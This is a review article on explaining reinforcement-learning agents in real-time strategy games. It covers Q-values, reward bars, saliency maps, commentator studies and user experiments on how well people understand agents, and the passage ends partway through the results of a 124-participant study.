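# Explaining reinforcement learning agents in real-time strategy games: explanation types and what user studies found

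## Real-time strategy games, learning agents and how understanding is measured

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that rates the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Programs trained this way can play complicated video games at a professional level, but their decisions come from neural networks, and a person cannot read the learned numbers inside a network as reasons. Real-time strategy games are now one of the settings in which researchers build explanations for such agents and test them on players and novices.

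### The games

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, players gather resources, build bases and command armies simultaneously instead of taking turns. For example, a StarCraft II player might start by sending a dozen workers to mine minerals and spending the first income on more workers. Soon one worker leaves the mine to build a barracks, which starts producing soldiers. The player now has enough minerals for either a second barracks or a second mining base, and chooses the base. Three minutes later, enemy troops arrive from a part of the map the player never scouted, and the few soldiers at home cannot hold them off.

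According to *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many decisions in real-time strategy games show their effects only minutes later, while the opponent keeps changing the conditions under which the player made them. A spectator who sees only a lost fight therefore has little chance of tracing it back to a decision about a second mining base. Players also see enemy units only where friendly units are close enough to spot them, so a spectator who sees the whole map may call a move foolish when it was sensible given what the player knew.

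The size of these games is another difficulty. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent that DeepMind presented in 2019, rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe each of its actions as a combination of choices: one of several hundred action types, the units that receive the order, the target, and when the agent will next observe and act. They estimate that these give about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a ten-minute game contains thousands of steps and may involve hundreds of units. Experimenters cannot show participants that many options, so some have built smaller games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built one in which the agent picks one of four targets at each decision.

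Large language models now play RTS games too. Tian and colleagues divide the work of playing Red Alert among several model-driven agents, one for strategy, one for logistics and one for combat. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests a language-model agent against the built-in opponents of StarCraft II. Speed is a known weakness. According to *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026), the volume of game data makes the model's input so long that its answers come too late. These agents state their plans in words. The user studies of explanation in RTS games, most of them from 2018 to 2022, instead concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, which output commands and, at most, some numbers.

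### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions of reinforcement learning terms. A state, *s*, is a set of features that describes the situation, such as the minerals in stock and the health of each unit. When the agent sees only part of the state, as in StarCraft II, that part is called an observation. An action, *a*, is something the agent can do in that state. A reward, *r*, is a number that rates the immediate outcome. A policy, π, is a rule that either selects one action for each state or assigns a probability to every action available in it.

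The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole game, so it needs an estimate of what an action will bring later on. The Q-value, *Q(s, a)*, is that estimate: the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. Most systems count distant rewards for less by means of a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that the Q-value is the expected value of

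r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent with γ = 0.9 might have three options. If it attacks now, it gains 20 points but loses 30 in the next step, when enemy reinforcements arrive, so the Q-value of attacking is 20 − 0.9 × 30 = −7. If it trains a worker, it gains nothing now and 10 points in each of the next two steps, for a Q-value of 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. If it builds a barracks, it loses 5 points now and gains 40 two steps later, for a Q-value of −5 + 0.81 × 40 = 27.4. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so it builds the barracks, although attacking offers the best immediate reward.

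In practice the agent does not know the future rewards and has to learn its Q-values from play. One common method, Q-learning, corrects the old estimate a little after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here *s′* is the state the agent reaches, the maximum is taken over the actions *a′* available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent builds the barracks, loses 5 points and reaches a state whose best action has a Q-value of 30. Based on this step, building the barracks is worth −5 + 0.9 × 30 = 22. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 27.4 towards 22, to 26.86.

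A viewer who could read these numbers would know that the agent prefers the barracks to the worker, and by how much, but not why. Anderson and colleagues make this complaint about single Q-values, which rank the actions but hide the gains and losses behind the ranking. Some agents do not rank actions by Q-value. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then improved by an actor-critic method, in which the network learns action probabilities directly and a separate estimate of expected reward is used only to guide training. Explanations that break Q-values into parts therefore require an agent that uses Q-values to choose its actions.

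### Kinds of explanation

Researchers commonly sort explanations by scope. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) defines a local explanation as one that accounts for a specific decision, and a global explanation as one that accounts for the model's behaviour in general. It also separates intrinsic methods, which build an agent simple enough to understand from the start, from post-hoc methods, which explain a finished agent, often through a simpler surrogate model. Seven kinds of explanation recur in work on game-playing agents.

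| Explanation | What a person sees | Question it answers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | The parts of the game state to which the agent's output is most sensitive, marked in brighter colours | What in this situation mattered to the decision? | Local |
| Reward bars | A chart that splits the Q-value of each action into kinds of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies | What does the agent expect to gain and lose by each action? | Local |
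| Causal chain | A path through a graph of game variables, from an action to the goal it serves | Why this action, and why not another? | Local |
| Search tree | Possible moves and replies, with the states that the agent predicts after each | What does the agent expect to happen next? | Local |
| Policy summary | A short selection of telling moments, or a condensed description of the strategy | How does the agent play in general? | Global |
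| Counterfactual | An altered state or action, together with the different result | What would have had to be different? | Local |
| Verbal explanation | One or more plain sentences | Depends on the content; most often, why did the agent do that? | Either |

The boundaries are less firm than a table suggests. Puiutta and Veith classify reward decomposition, the technique behind reward bars, as a global explanation, while Saulières classifies it as a method for explaining a single action. Each chart is local in that it explains one decision, but someone who has seen a dozen of them may well be able to tell what the agent prioritizes in general. Several experiments depend on this, because they show participants only local explanations and then ask them to describe the agent as a whole.

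### Measures of understanding, satisfaction and trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of measures for explanations that many later studies draw on. It starts from the hypotheses that good explanations satisfy users and improve their mental model, or inner picture of how the system works, and that a better mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Any of these links could fail, so a measurement of one outcome is poor evidence about the others.

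Task prediction is a quick way to probe a mental model. A person looks at a state of the game and predicts what the agent will do next, and the answer is either right or wrong. The percentage of right answers means little by itself, because blind guessing among four possible targets yields 25%, and nearly everyone may answer correctly without help in an obvious situation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend that studies include a condition with no explanation. They also note that the test rules out any explanation that names the coming action, since that would give the answer away. Hoffman and colleagues would ask participants to give a confidence rating and a reason for every prediction, which helps to separate insight from luck.

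A person can also know an agent's next action without knowing its goal. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four different goals in the arcade game Ms. Pacman and asked 100 people which goal an agent was pursuing. When the explanation was a sentence describing the agent's next action, people chose the right goal 28.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The explanation gave them the answer to a task-prediction question, but most could not identify the goal. An order to build a barracks in an RTS game presumably reveals more about a plan than a step to the left in Ms. Pacman's maze, but knowing the next action will still differ from knowing the goal.

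Free-text descriptions come closer to capturing the whole mental model. Participants write down how they think the agent decides, and researchers label each idea from a fixed list, award points for correct ideas and deduct points for errors. In Anderson and colleagues' rubric, for example, four basic concepts are each worth a quarter of the score. Two researchers usually code a share of the answers separately to check that they agree. The method favours people who write well and gives credit only for ideas on the researchers' list. A good description also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and they advise researchers to use more than one method.

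People who decide whether an agent is fit for use need to be able to find its faults. To test this, researchers ask participants to watch the agent, with or without explanations, and point out where it goes wrong. Hoffman and colleagues describe a related exercise, the glitch detector task, in which people look for errors in an explanation. They say its main drawback is that somebody has to build the glitches in. Tests with agents have the same problem, because researchers can only score faults they already know about. A planted fault may also be easier to spot than one that training produced by accident. The score must also count false alarms, because otherwise a participant who objected to every decision would get full marks.

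Researchers measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Hoffman and colleagues has eight statements, each rated from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). They cover whether the explanation makes the system understandable, is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, helps the person use the system and reach their own goals, and shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it. The companion trust scale also has eight statements, on topics including confidence, predictability, reliability and speed. Its statement about being wary of the system is scored in reverse, as the copy of the scale in *Features of Explainability* (2022) specifies.

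The evidence for these scales is thinner than their popularity suggests. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 practitioners judge a nine-statement draft of the satisfaction scale, then dropped one statement that many found confusing. They report high internal consistency, which means answers to different statements tend to rise and fall together. They tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones with only eight volunteers from one institute, whose total scores averaged 42.75 for the good explanations and 30.00 for the bad. The final scale's eight five-point statements can total at most 40, so that test must have used a different version. They did not test the trust scale themselves in 2018, but argued for it from its overlap with older questionnaires.

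Even a well-built rating scale measures only people's impressions. In the Ms. Pacman study, people's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they identified the goal. With the sentence about the next action, more confident answers were less accurate. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cites earlier work in which self-ratings fell after people took a test of their mental model, so the order of the questionnaire and the test matters. Higher trust scores are not always better, because a good explanation of an agent that plays badly should lower trust. Hoffman and colleagues therefore speak of appropriate trust, and they recommend measuring it repeatedly, after people have had considerable experience with the system.

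Finally, in joint play, a person and an agent play on the same side, and researchers record how well they do together. This is the most direct test of explanations meant to support teamwork, and Shymanski cites an argument that neither opinions nor mental-model tests predict a team's performance well. But Gyevnar and Towers point out that a team can score well without any explanation, for instance because the agent is strong enough to make up for a weak partner. Hoffman and colleagues report that people who ran a simulated industrial process could even perform well while misunderstanding the system. An RTS game also keeps running while a player reads, so an explanation that is clear in a paused replay may take more attention than it is worth in a live match.

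### Comparing explanations in an experiment

Researchers test whether an explanation helps by comparing people who see it with people who see a different one or none. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version. Anderson and colleagues had four groups: one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. People differ in skill and patience, and random assignment evens this out only on average, so the groups have to be fairly large.

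In a within-subjects design, every participant sees every version and serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer people. However, seeing earlier versions can affect how participants respond to later ones. Someone who has understood an agent from the first explanation still has that understanding when they see the second, and may be tired by the last. Towers and colleagues showed all four of their explanations to each of their 100 participants, in a random order for each person. Randomizing the order spreads these effects evenly across the explanations but does not remove them.

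Any two groups will differ somewhat by luck. A p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation made no difference (the null hypothesis). Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and Anderson and colleagues label values between 0.05 and 0.1 marginally significant. The p-value is not the probability that the explanation is useless. It also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, which has to be judged from the scores themselves. A trivial gain can be significant in a study with thousands of participants, and a large gain can fail to reach significance in a study with eight.

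Towers and colleagues tested, for each of their four explanations, whether correct and incorrect answers took different amounts of time. Only the sentence about the next action had a p-value below 0.05, at 0.029. The other three p-values were 0.900, 0.819 and 0.632. Even if time made no difference, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one p-value under 0.05. The 0.029 is therefore weak evidence of a difference, though it is a reason to repeat the test with new participants.

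## What commentators explain and what viewers want to know

Some of the earliest work on explaining RTS play recorded how people explain these games to each other, with no learning agent involved. Researchers studied people because a person explaining a match has much the same problem as a program explaining an agent. Far more happens than anyone can comment on, and the listener has little time. The researchers looked at what experienced players and professional commentators chose to explain, and at what viewers asked when trying to understand a player. In all but one of these studies, that player was a person.

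### Experienced players and novices

*Explaining how to play real-time strategy games* (Metoyer, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) examined which concepts players use. The researchers hoped to design tools that would let players annotate their games for machine learning. The study used Wargus, a game equivalent to the commercial Warcraft II. Five students with more than 20 hours of experience each played two games against the computer and explained aloud what they were doing. A novice sat beside each player and asked about anything unclear. Unlike commentators, the players were explaining their own play, so they knew the reasons for it.

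The researchers cut the transcripts into units of about a clause each and labelled every unit. Facts about the game (for example, that farms supply food) made up 34.6% of the units, instructions (for example, to build a farm) 12.1%, and goals only 7.9%. This surprised the researchers, because the same players, who mostly talked about the immediate situation while playing, summed up their strategies briefly and in general terms in a questionnaire after the session.

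Novices asked questions throughout, especially after instructions. The next statement after a question was a fact 44.9% of the time and a goal 1.9% of the time. A novice who did not understand an order to build something therefore often heard more about the situation, but rarely what the order was for. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five players on one small map, but professionals also preferred to talk about what was happening at the moment.

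### What StarCraft commentators say

Professional StarCraft II matches have live commentators, known as shoutcasters, who usually work in pairs. They can see the whole map but not the players' thoughts, so they are in roughly the same position as someone watching an agent without access to its network. In *How the Experts Do It* (2018), Dodge, Penney and colleagues analysed commentary by sixteen shoutcasters on ten tournament games between human professionals.

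After removing jokes and other irrelevant remarks, the researchers had 1,024 explanations. Broadcast viewers cannot ask questions, so the researchers worked out which unspoken question each explanation answered. They took most of their question categories from Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had studied what people want to know about automated systems, and added one for judgements of a player's actions. Two researchers independently labelled about a third of the explanations and reached 80% agreement.

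| Question answered | Content of the remark | Explanations | Share of the 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | What a player did, or anything about the state of the game | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen? | What a player could have done, or what will happen | 376 | 37% |
| How to? | Rules, advice and general strategy | 233 | 23% |
| How good or bad was that? | A judgement of an action | 112 | 11% |
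| Why did? | The reason for an action | 27 | 3% |
| Why didn't? | The reason for not taking an action | 6 | under 1% |

The shares total more than 100% because one explanation could answer several questions. All the commentator pairs divided their remarks among the categories in similar proportions.

Dodge and colleagues had expected the commentators to give more reasons. In one of Lim and Dey's studies, about 48 of 250 people (19%) asked for a why explanation, more than asked for any other type. The size of the gap between that 19% and the commentators' 3% means little, because the first is a share of people and the second a share of remarks. The low rank of why explanations among the commentators' answers is a more solid finding.

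Commentators gave more reasons than the 33 why answers suggest, because that count depends on how the researchers drew the categories. A remark counted as a why answer only if it connected two moments, as when one commentator explained that a player who had now seen two enemy flying units would invest in air defences. Another said that when four enemy units are on your side of the map, you need more cheap fighters, which means fewer workers. The researchers counted this as how-to advice, although it also tells a viewer why the player had stopped making workers. When a commentator praised a player for going around the edges because he could not win a frontal fight, they counted the remark as a judgement. Penney, Dodge and colleagues add in the 2021 joint journal version, *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, that cutting overlapping live speech into sentences may have split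 some why answers in half.

The researchers consider these substitutes a sensible way to save effort. A commentator who says what is happening and what could follow does not have to recall or look up an earlier state of the game, and a knowledgeable viewer can infer the connection to earlier events. Finding that connection is also hard for a program, since it has to work out which of many earlier actions led to the outcome. For this reason, some later systems use causal graphs to answer why and why-not questions.

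Commentators also conveyed strategy in a word or two. When one of them called a player's third base "really quick", viewers could infer that the player was investing in income rather than soldiers. They often gave exact numbers for workers, whose loss hurts a player badly, but tended to describe armies with phrases like "a lot of". Such shorthand suits viewers who already know the game, but a novice who doesn't know when a third base normally appears can't infer the strategy from hearing that this one is early.

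### How commentators find their information

To describe how commentators searched, Dodge and colleagues used information foraging theory, which compares a person looking for information to an animal hunting for food. The prey is the information the person wants, in this case evidence of how a player makes decisions. Patches are places that may contain it, such as a region of the map or a panel of statistics. Cues are signs that point towards a patch, and scent is the person's guess at how useful following a cue would be. According to the theory, people stay in a patch until another seems to offer enough extra value to justify the effort of getting there, though they can misjudge both the value and the effort.

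By default, the commentators kept the production panel on screen, which lists everything each player is currently building. They switched to the list of existing units 51 times, 30 of them because combat was approaching. After a fight they sometimes looked at the losses. They limited the display to one player's view 36 times, usually to judge how well that player had scouted. They opened panels that measured performance, such as income or units lost, only 18 times in ten games.

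The researchers conclude that an explanation system should make an agent's current actions and its view of the map easy to access, and give less prominence to measures of how well it is doing. But three of the ten pairs made 43 of the 51 visits to the unit list, so the loop from production panel to unit list and back describes some commentators much better than others. The choice of patches also reflects the game's interface, which has no panel for attacks or scouting trips in progress, so commentators had to find these by moving the camera. One pair, watching a fight at one base, noticed only afterwards that a second fight had destroyed a base elsewhere.

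### What players ask about a supposed agent

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied how experienced players look for information when they assess a StarCraft agent. They recruited 20 undergraduates from outside computer science who had at least ten hours of StarCraft experience. The students worked in pairs, watching a 16-minute replay that they could pause, rewind and inspect, and wrote down the decisions they considered critical to the outcome.

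The researchers told the students that one of the two players was an AI, still under development and with some flaws. The player was actually a human professional, because the researchers could find no program at the time that played well enough, and they also wanted a game that commentators had already covered. The students believed the researchers, and one remarked that the player must have been programmed to behave as it did. The results are therefore good evidence of what people ask when they think they are judging a program, but they can't show whether the students would have understood a real one.

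The students asked each other 202 questions, and 148 of these (73%) were what questions. Only 21 (10%) were about why the player did or did not do something. Many of the what questions were basic, such as what kind of unit the student was looking at, or whether a building was the player's first or second of its type. About half of the why questions came when the student saw something unexpected or did not see something they expected, such as when a large army sat in a corner instead of joining a fight. This agrees with Lim and Dey's finding that people ask for reasons more often when a system surprises them. Penney and colleagues suggest that an explanation system could compare the agent's play with the standard sequences in which people construct buildings, and prepare a why explanation wherever the agent deviates from them.

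Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and two other pairs asked one question each, so the totals mostly reflect what two pairs asked. The students could also ask questions only of each other. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that people may not bother to ask a question that neither their partner nor the screen can answer, and questions about an opponent's reasons are of this kind. Some students expressed their puzzlement in statements instead, such as remarking that it was interesting the AI still hadn't taken a certain resource. The small number of spoken why questions is therefore weak evidence that people don't want reasons.

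### What searching cost them

Answering even a simple question could take a lot of searching. One pair took seven steps to find out whether a player was building anything new, because they clicked through the buildings on the map. A menu would have shown them in two clicks. Only three of the ten pairs kept the production panel on screen throughout, as the commentators did.

The students took almost 34 minutes on average to work through the 16-minute replay, and the slowest pair took just over an hour. The researchers asked them why they had looked where they did, and sorted the 141 answers. In 46% of the answers, the students were monitoring something already under way, such as a fight. In 25% they were following up a new event, and in 21% they were checking whether something they knew about had changed.

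Penney and colleagues contrast this with earlier foraging research on programmers. A programmer looking for a bug has a few leads at a time, but each may run through a long chain of files. In an RTS game, most leads are short, but there are many of them, they change constantly, and some disappear before anyone has followed them. Viewers can rewind to see an event they missed, but they then have to keep both the earlier and later states of the game in mind. One student complained that they couldn't keep track of everything that was happening.

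The students missed decisions that they clearly considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed decisions to build a new base as critical, but only one pair marked all eight points in the replay where the player or the opponent built one. The researchers traced nine omissions to distractions, eight of which involved fighting or units that might be about to fight. Scouting decisions almost disappeared from the lists once combat began, even though scouting continued. Professional commentators on the same game kept talking about scouting.

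An explanation that appears only on request would not help these students much, since they could not ask about a decision they had not noticed. It seems more useful for the system to flag the decision first. Penney and colleagues propose, but did not test, a fast recommender that suggests where to look next and something like a to-do list where viewers could save a development for later.

### When the player really was a program

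DeepMind then published matches between AlphaStar and two professionals, TLO and MaNa, which let Penney and colleagues study commentary on a real program. AlphaStar beat each player 5–0, though MaNa won a later exhibition game. The researchers analysed live commentary by Artosis and Rotterdam, two shoutcasters who had appeared in the earlier study, and videos in which Artosis and MaNa went through the replays at their own pace. The researchers worked from published recordings and could not interview anyone.

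AlphaStar broke several conventions of human play. StarCraft players generally aim for 16 workers mining minerals at each base, which is also the target the game displays. AlphaStar often had more than 20. The commentators first treated this as a quirk, since the extra workers bring in only slightly more income, but it became harder to dismiss as AlphaStar kept winning. By the exhibition game, MaNa himself had 21 workers on minerals, and Artosis wondered aloud whether all professionals had been making too few.

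Artosis later returned to the replays with this question, compared the players' incomes, and came up with two possible reasons for the surplus. The extra workers could replace those lost in a raid, and they could move to the next base as soon as it was ready. Both reasons are sensible, but neither came from AlphaStar. Penney and colleagues point out that he had explained why anyone might make so many workers, not why this agent did. Artosis himself warned, "You don't want to just rationalize everything." The professionals had also faced several differently trained versions of AlphaStar, so a pattern across games did not necessarily come from a single policy.

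The same thing happened with single moves. AlphaStar once placed a support building inside MaNa's base, and Artosis called it about as worthless as anything could be. After about eight minutes of analysis, he decided that it had distracted MaNa's units at a critical time and had been worth building. MaNa gave the building no credit and blamed his own mistakes. Two experts with the full replay did not agree on whether the move had helped, let alone on why AlphaStar had made it.

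Human commentary is only a limited model for explanation systems. Anyone can check a commentator's "what" statements against the replay, but the "why" statements are guesses. Those guesses are probably better for a human professional, who has learned the same conventions as the commentator, than for a program that learned partly by playing against itself. A system with access to the agent's own calculations could at least base its explanations on them rather than on what seems plausible.

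### A test of why against what

The commentary studies found that professional commentators offer few reasons, which is puzzling because other experiments had found that reasons help people understand a system. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed people examples of a system's operation with automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger trust, while explanations of why it did not behave in some other way led to lower understanding.

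Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021), in *Wait, But Why?*, turned the possible reasons into predictions that an experiment could separate:

- Informed viewers may not need further explanation. In that case, extra text would leave their memory of the match unchanged, or make it worse by distracting them.
- Viewers may benefit from explanations but lack the attention to take in reasons during a live match. In that case, short what explanations would give the best recall, and why explanations would demand the most effort.
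- Viewers may be able to follow reasons that commentators cannot produce quickly enough. In that case, why explanations would give the best recall.

The experiment used Dota 2, a multiplayer online battle arena game in which two teams of five fight over resources and objectives. The genre is closely related to RTS, and Dota 2 has the same continuous action and partly hidden map. All ten players in the match were human professionals. The researchers recruited active Dota 2 players online and kept the results of 111 who met their attention criteria.

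Everyone watched the first ten minutes of the match with the original commentary. One group saw only the video. The other two groups also had a map beside it, where markers appeared for 12 events. Clicking a marker opened a short text, which gave one group a summary of what had happened, based on the commentary, and gave the other group reasons written by highly ranked players who had studied the replay. Participants could not pause the video. Afterwards they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale and took a quiz of seven questions with ten options each.

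| Group | Average length of each text | Correct answers out of 7 | Mental effort, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | No text | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| Video and map with what explanations | 22 words | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Video and map with why explanations | 75 words | 4.64 | 6.20 |

The three groups differed significantly in both recall (p = 0.019) and effort (p = 0.024). In pairwise comparisons, people with "what" explanations remembered significantly more than those with the video alone, and people with "why" explanations reported significantly more effort than those with the video alone. The two groups with explanations did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

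Robertson and colleagues conclude that informed viewers benefit from explanations but lack the mental resources to process reasons in real time. The first claim has better support than the second. They predicted that the what group would outperform both other groups, but it outperformed only the video-only group. The what and why groups differed by 0.39 of a question, which could easily be due to chance. The why group also scored higher than the video-only group, though not significantly, so there is no sign that reasons did harm.

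The why explanations were also more than three times as long as the what explanations. At the 238 words a minute that the researchers cite, reading all 12 texts would have taken about one minute of the ten-minute video for what explanations, or almost four for why explanations. Robertson and colleagues accept that this probably contributed to the extra effort. The experiment therefore can't separate the difficulty of following a reason from the burden of reading more text during a match.

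The quiz also favoured the what group. Every question was about which player had done something, such as landing the first attack, and none was about a cause. The researchers chose this format because only one group had received reasons, but as a result they never measured what a why explanation is supposed to improve. The what texts repeated things the commentators had just said, so that group also encountered many of the events twice.

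Even the advantage over the video-only group may have another cause. People in the two map groups had to open at least half of the texts to stay in the results. This requirement could not apply to the video-only group, so it may have removed some of the less attentive viewers from the map groups alone. However, the what group had the lowest average skill rating of the three, which would be expected to lower its score.

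Time pressure is still a reasonable explanation for the commentators' habits, and Robertson and colleagues suggest waiting for lulls in the action to give reasons. But it doesn't explain why the students in the StarCraft study, who could pause the replay whenever they liked, still asked mostly "what" questions. They may have needed to establish what was happening before they could wonder why, or seen no point in asking a partner who didn't know. A fairer comparison would use texts of equal length and a quiz that covers causes as well as events, and would let some viewers pause.

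## Saliency maps and reward bars: an experiment with 124 novices

Anderson and colleagues tested two displays of an agent's estimates on people with no training in AI. Reward bars break down the Q-value of each action, and saliency maps mark the features of the game that most affect that value. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account of the same experiment, including the mental effort that the displays required.

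Both displays follow four principles that Todd Kulesza and colleagues proposed for explaining AI systems to non-experts: be iterative, be sound, be complete and do not overwhelm the user. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. In a study of a music recommender, Kulesza's group found that people understood the system's features better as explanations became more complete. But every addition gives people more to read, so completeness can conflict with not overwhelming them. Anderson and colleagues showed every input and output of their agent on the screen, which made this conflict hard to avoid.

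### A game with one choice at a time

In the game that Anderson and colleagues built, the agent controls one tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. The quadrants contain enemy and friendly targets, such as forts, cities and other tanks. At every decision point the agent has to attack something, even if only friendly targets are available. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or a friendly target loses health. After destroying a target, the agent moves to a new map with its remaining health. The game ends when the agent dies.

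Attacking a large fort may earn more points than attacking a small one because the large fort has more health. But a large fort also does more damage in return, so the agent may not survive to earn points on the next map. At the first decision point of the study, the agent attacked an enemy fort and earned 121 points, 21 for damaging it and 100 for destroying it.

### How reward bars work

The researchers divided the rewards into six types: damage to an enemy fort, destruction of an enemy fort, damage to a friendly fort, destruction of a friendly fort, damage to a town or city, and destruction of a town or city. An ordinary agent would receive only the sum. This agent received the six numbers separately and learned a separate Q-value, Q_c(s, a), for each type *c*. The overall Q-value of an action is the sum over the types:

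Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Researchers call this reward decomposition. Some had already used it to make agents learn faster, but here its purpose was explanation. A small neural network estimated each Q_c, and the agent updated the estimates after every move with an algorithm called SARSA:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α (R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′))

R_c is the reward of type *c* that the agent has just received, and *a′* is the action it will take next. As in Q-learning, each update moves the old estimate a little towards a target, which here is R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′). The agent trained for 30,000 games with a learning rate α of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9.

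Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's estimate for damage to friendly forts is −25. It attacks an enemy and no friendly fort loses health, so the reward for this type of damage is 0. The corresponding estimate for its next action is −40. The target is therefore 0 + 0.9 × (−40) = −36, and the new estimate is 0.9 × (−25) + 0.1 × (−36) = −26.1. The expected loss has grown, even though no friendly fort was damaged, because the agent predicts more damage later.

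All six updates use the same next action, so they add up to an ordinary SARSA update of the total. The agent then picks the action with the highest total. The bars therefore show the values the agent used to choose, not a later reconstruction of the choice. The following table gives the bars for two actions, again with invented numbers.

| Reward type | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort | Difference |
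|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | 70 | 40 | +30 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −25 | −30 | +5 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −10 | −20 | +10 |
| Town or city damaged | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Town or city destroyed | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| **Total (Q-value)** | **90** | **65** | **+25** |

The bars show that the agent expects the same 130 points from enemy forts with either option, and that it prefers the large fort because it expects less harm to its own side afterwards. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that large forts are worth more. Saulières calls a comparison of two actions by reward type a reward difference explanation.

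The method only works if the reward has parts that mean something to a viewer. If an agent receives a single reward for winning the match, a natural choice in a full RTS game, there is nothing to split. If the reward does have parts, someone has to separate them. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code into separate, named components.

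### How the saliency maps work

Reward bars show what the agent expects, but not which features of the game led to those expectations. To find out, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of one object at a time and measured how far the agent's estimate moved. They adapted the method from image classification, where researchers alter pixels. Altering whole objects instead produces changes that make sense in the game. For each Q_c(s, a), the procedure was as follows:

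1. Record the estimate for the current state.
2. Change one property of one object. The program could remove a tank, turn a friend into an enemy, make a large object small, turn a city into a fort, or change an object's health by 30%. Most of these changes also worked in reverse.
3. Give the altered state to the network and record the new estimate.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two estimates and colour the object's position accordingly, from black (no change) through red, orange and yellow to white.

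For example, the agent might estimate that damaging a large fort will earn 70 points. If the estimate falls to 45 when the program makes the fort small, the fort gets a value of 25 on the size map. If it falls to 5 when the program makes the fort a friend, the fort gets 65 on the friend/enemy map. For health, the program tries both an increase and a decrease, and keeps the larger change in the estimate.

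There were five such maps, one for each property. To set the brightness, the researchers divided each value by the highest value for that kind of map across 16,855 games. Equally bright spots on different maps can therefore represent different values, because each kind of map had its own maximum.

The maps also don't show the direction of an effect. A bright spot on the health map shows that the estimate depends on the fort's health, but not whether more health makes the fort a better or worse target. Participants had to infer that from the agent's actions. The tutorial compared the maps to "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to grasp but somewhat misleading, because the network processes the whole state at once and the maps measure how sensitive its estimates are to changes in that state.

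### Participants and procedure

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants were novices in AI, but 97 of them had at least ten hours of experience with RTS games. Judging by the published tests, 31 people were in the control group, 31 saw saliency maps, 32 saw reward bars and 30 saw both.

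After a 20-minute tutorial, all participants went through the same 14 decision points from four games. At each point, they saw the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and gave a reason. They then saw the agent's choice and, unless they were in the control group, the explanation. They had 12 minutes for the first decision point and eight for each of the others. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions.

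This order prevented an explanation from giving away the answer. To predict well, people had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation.

### What people wrote about the agent

The scoring rubric assigned 25 points to each of four basic ideas: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations earned a few extra points. Anderson and colleagues report three comparisons.

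| Higher-scoring people | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both displays | Control group | 0.005 |
| Saw reward bars, with or without maps | Everyone who saw no bars | 0.012 |
| Saw saliency maps, with or without bars | Everyone who saw no maps | 0.086 |

The group with both displays did substantially better than the control group. Based on the variance figures in the journal version, their averages differed by about 23 points, though the standard deviation within each group was also large, at about 31.

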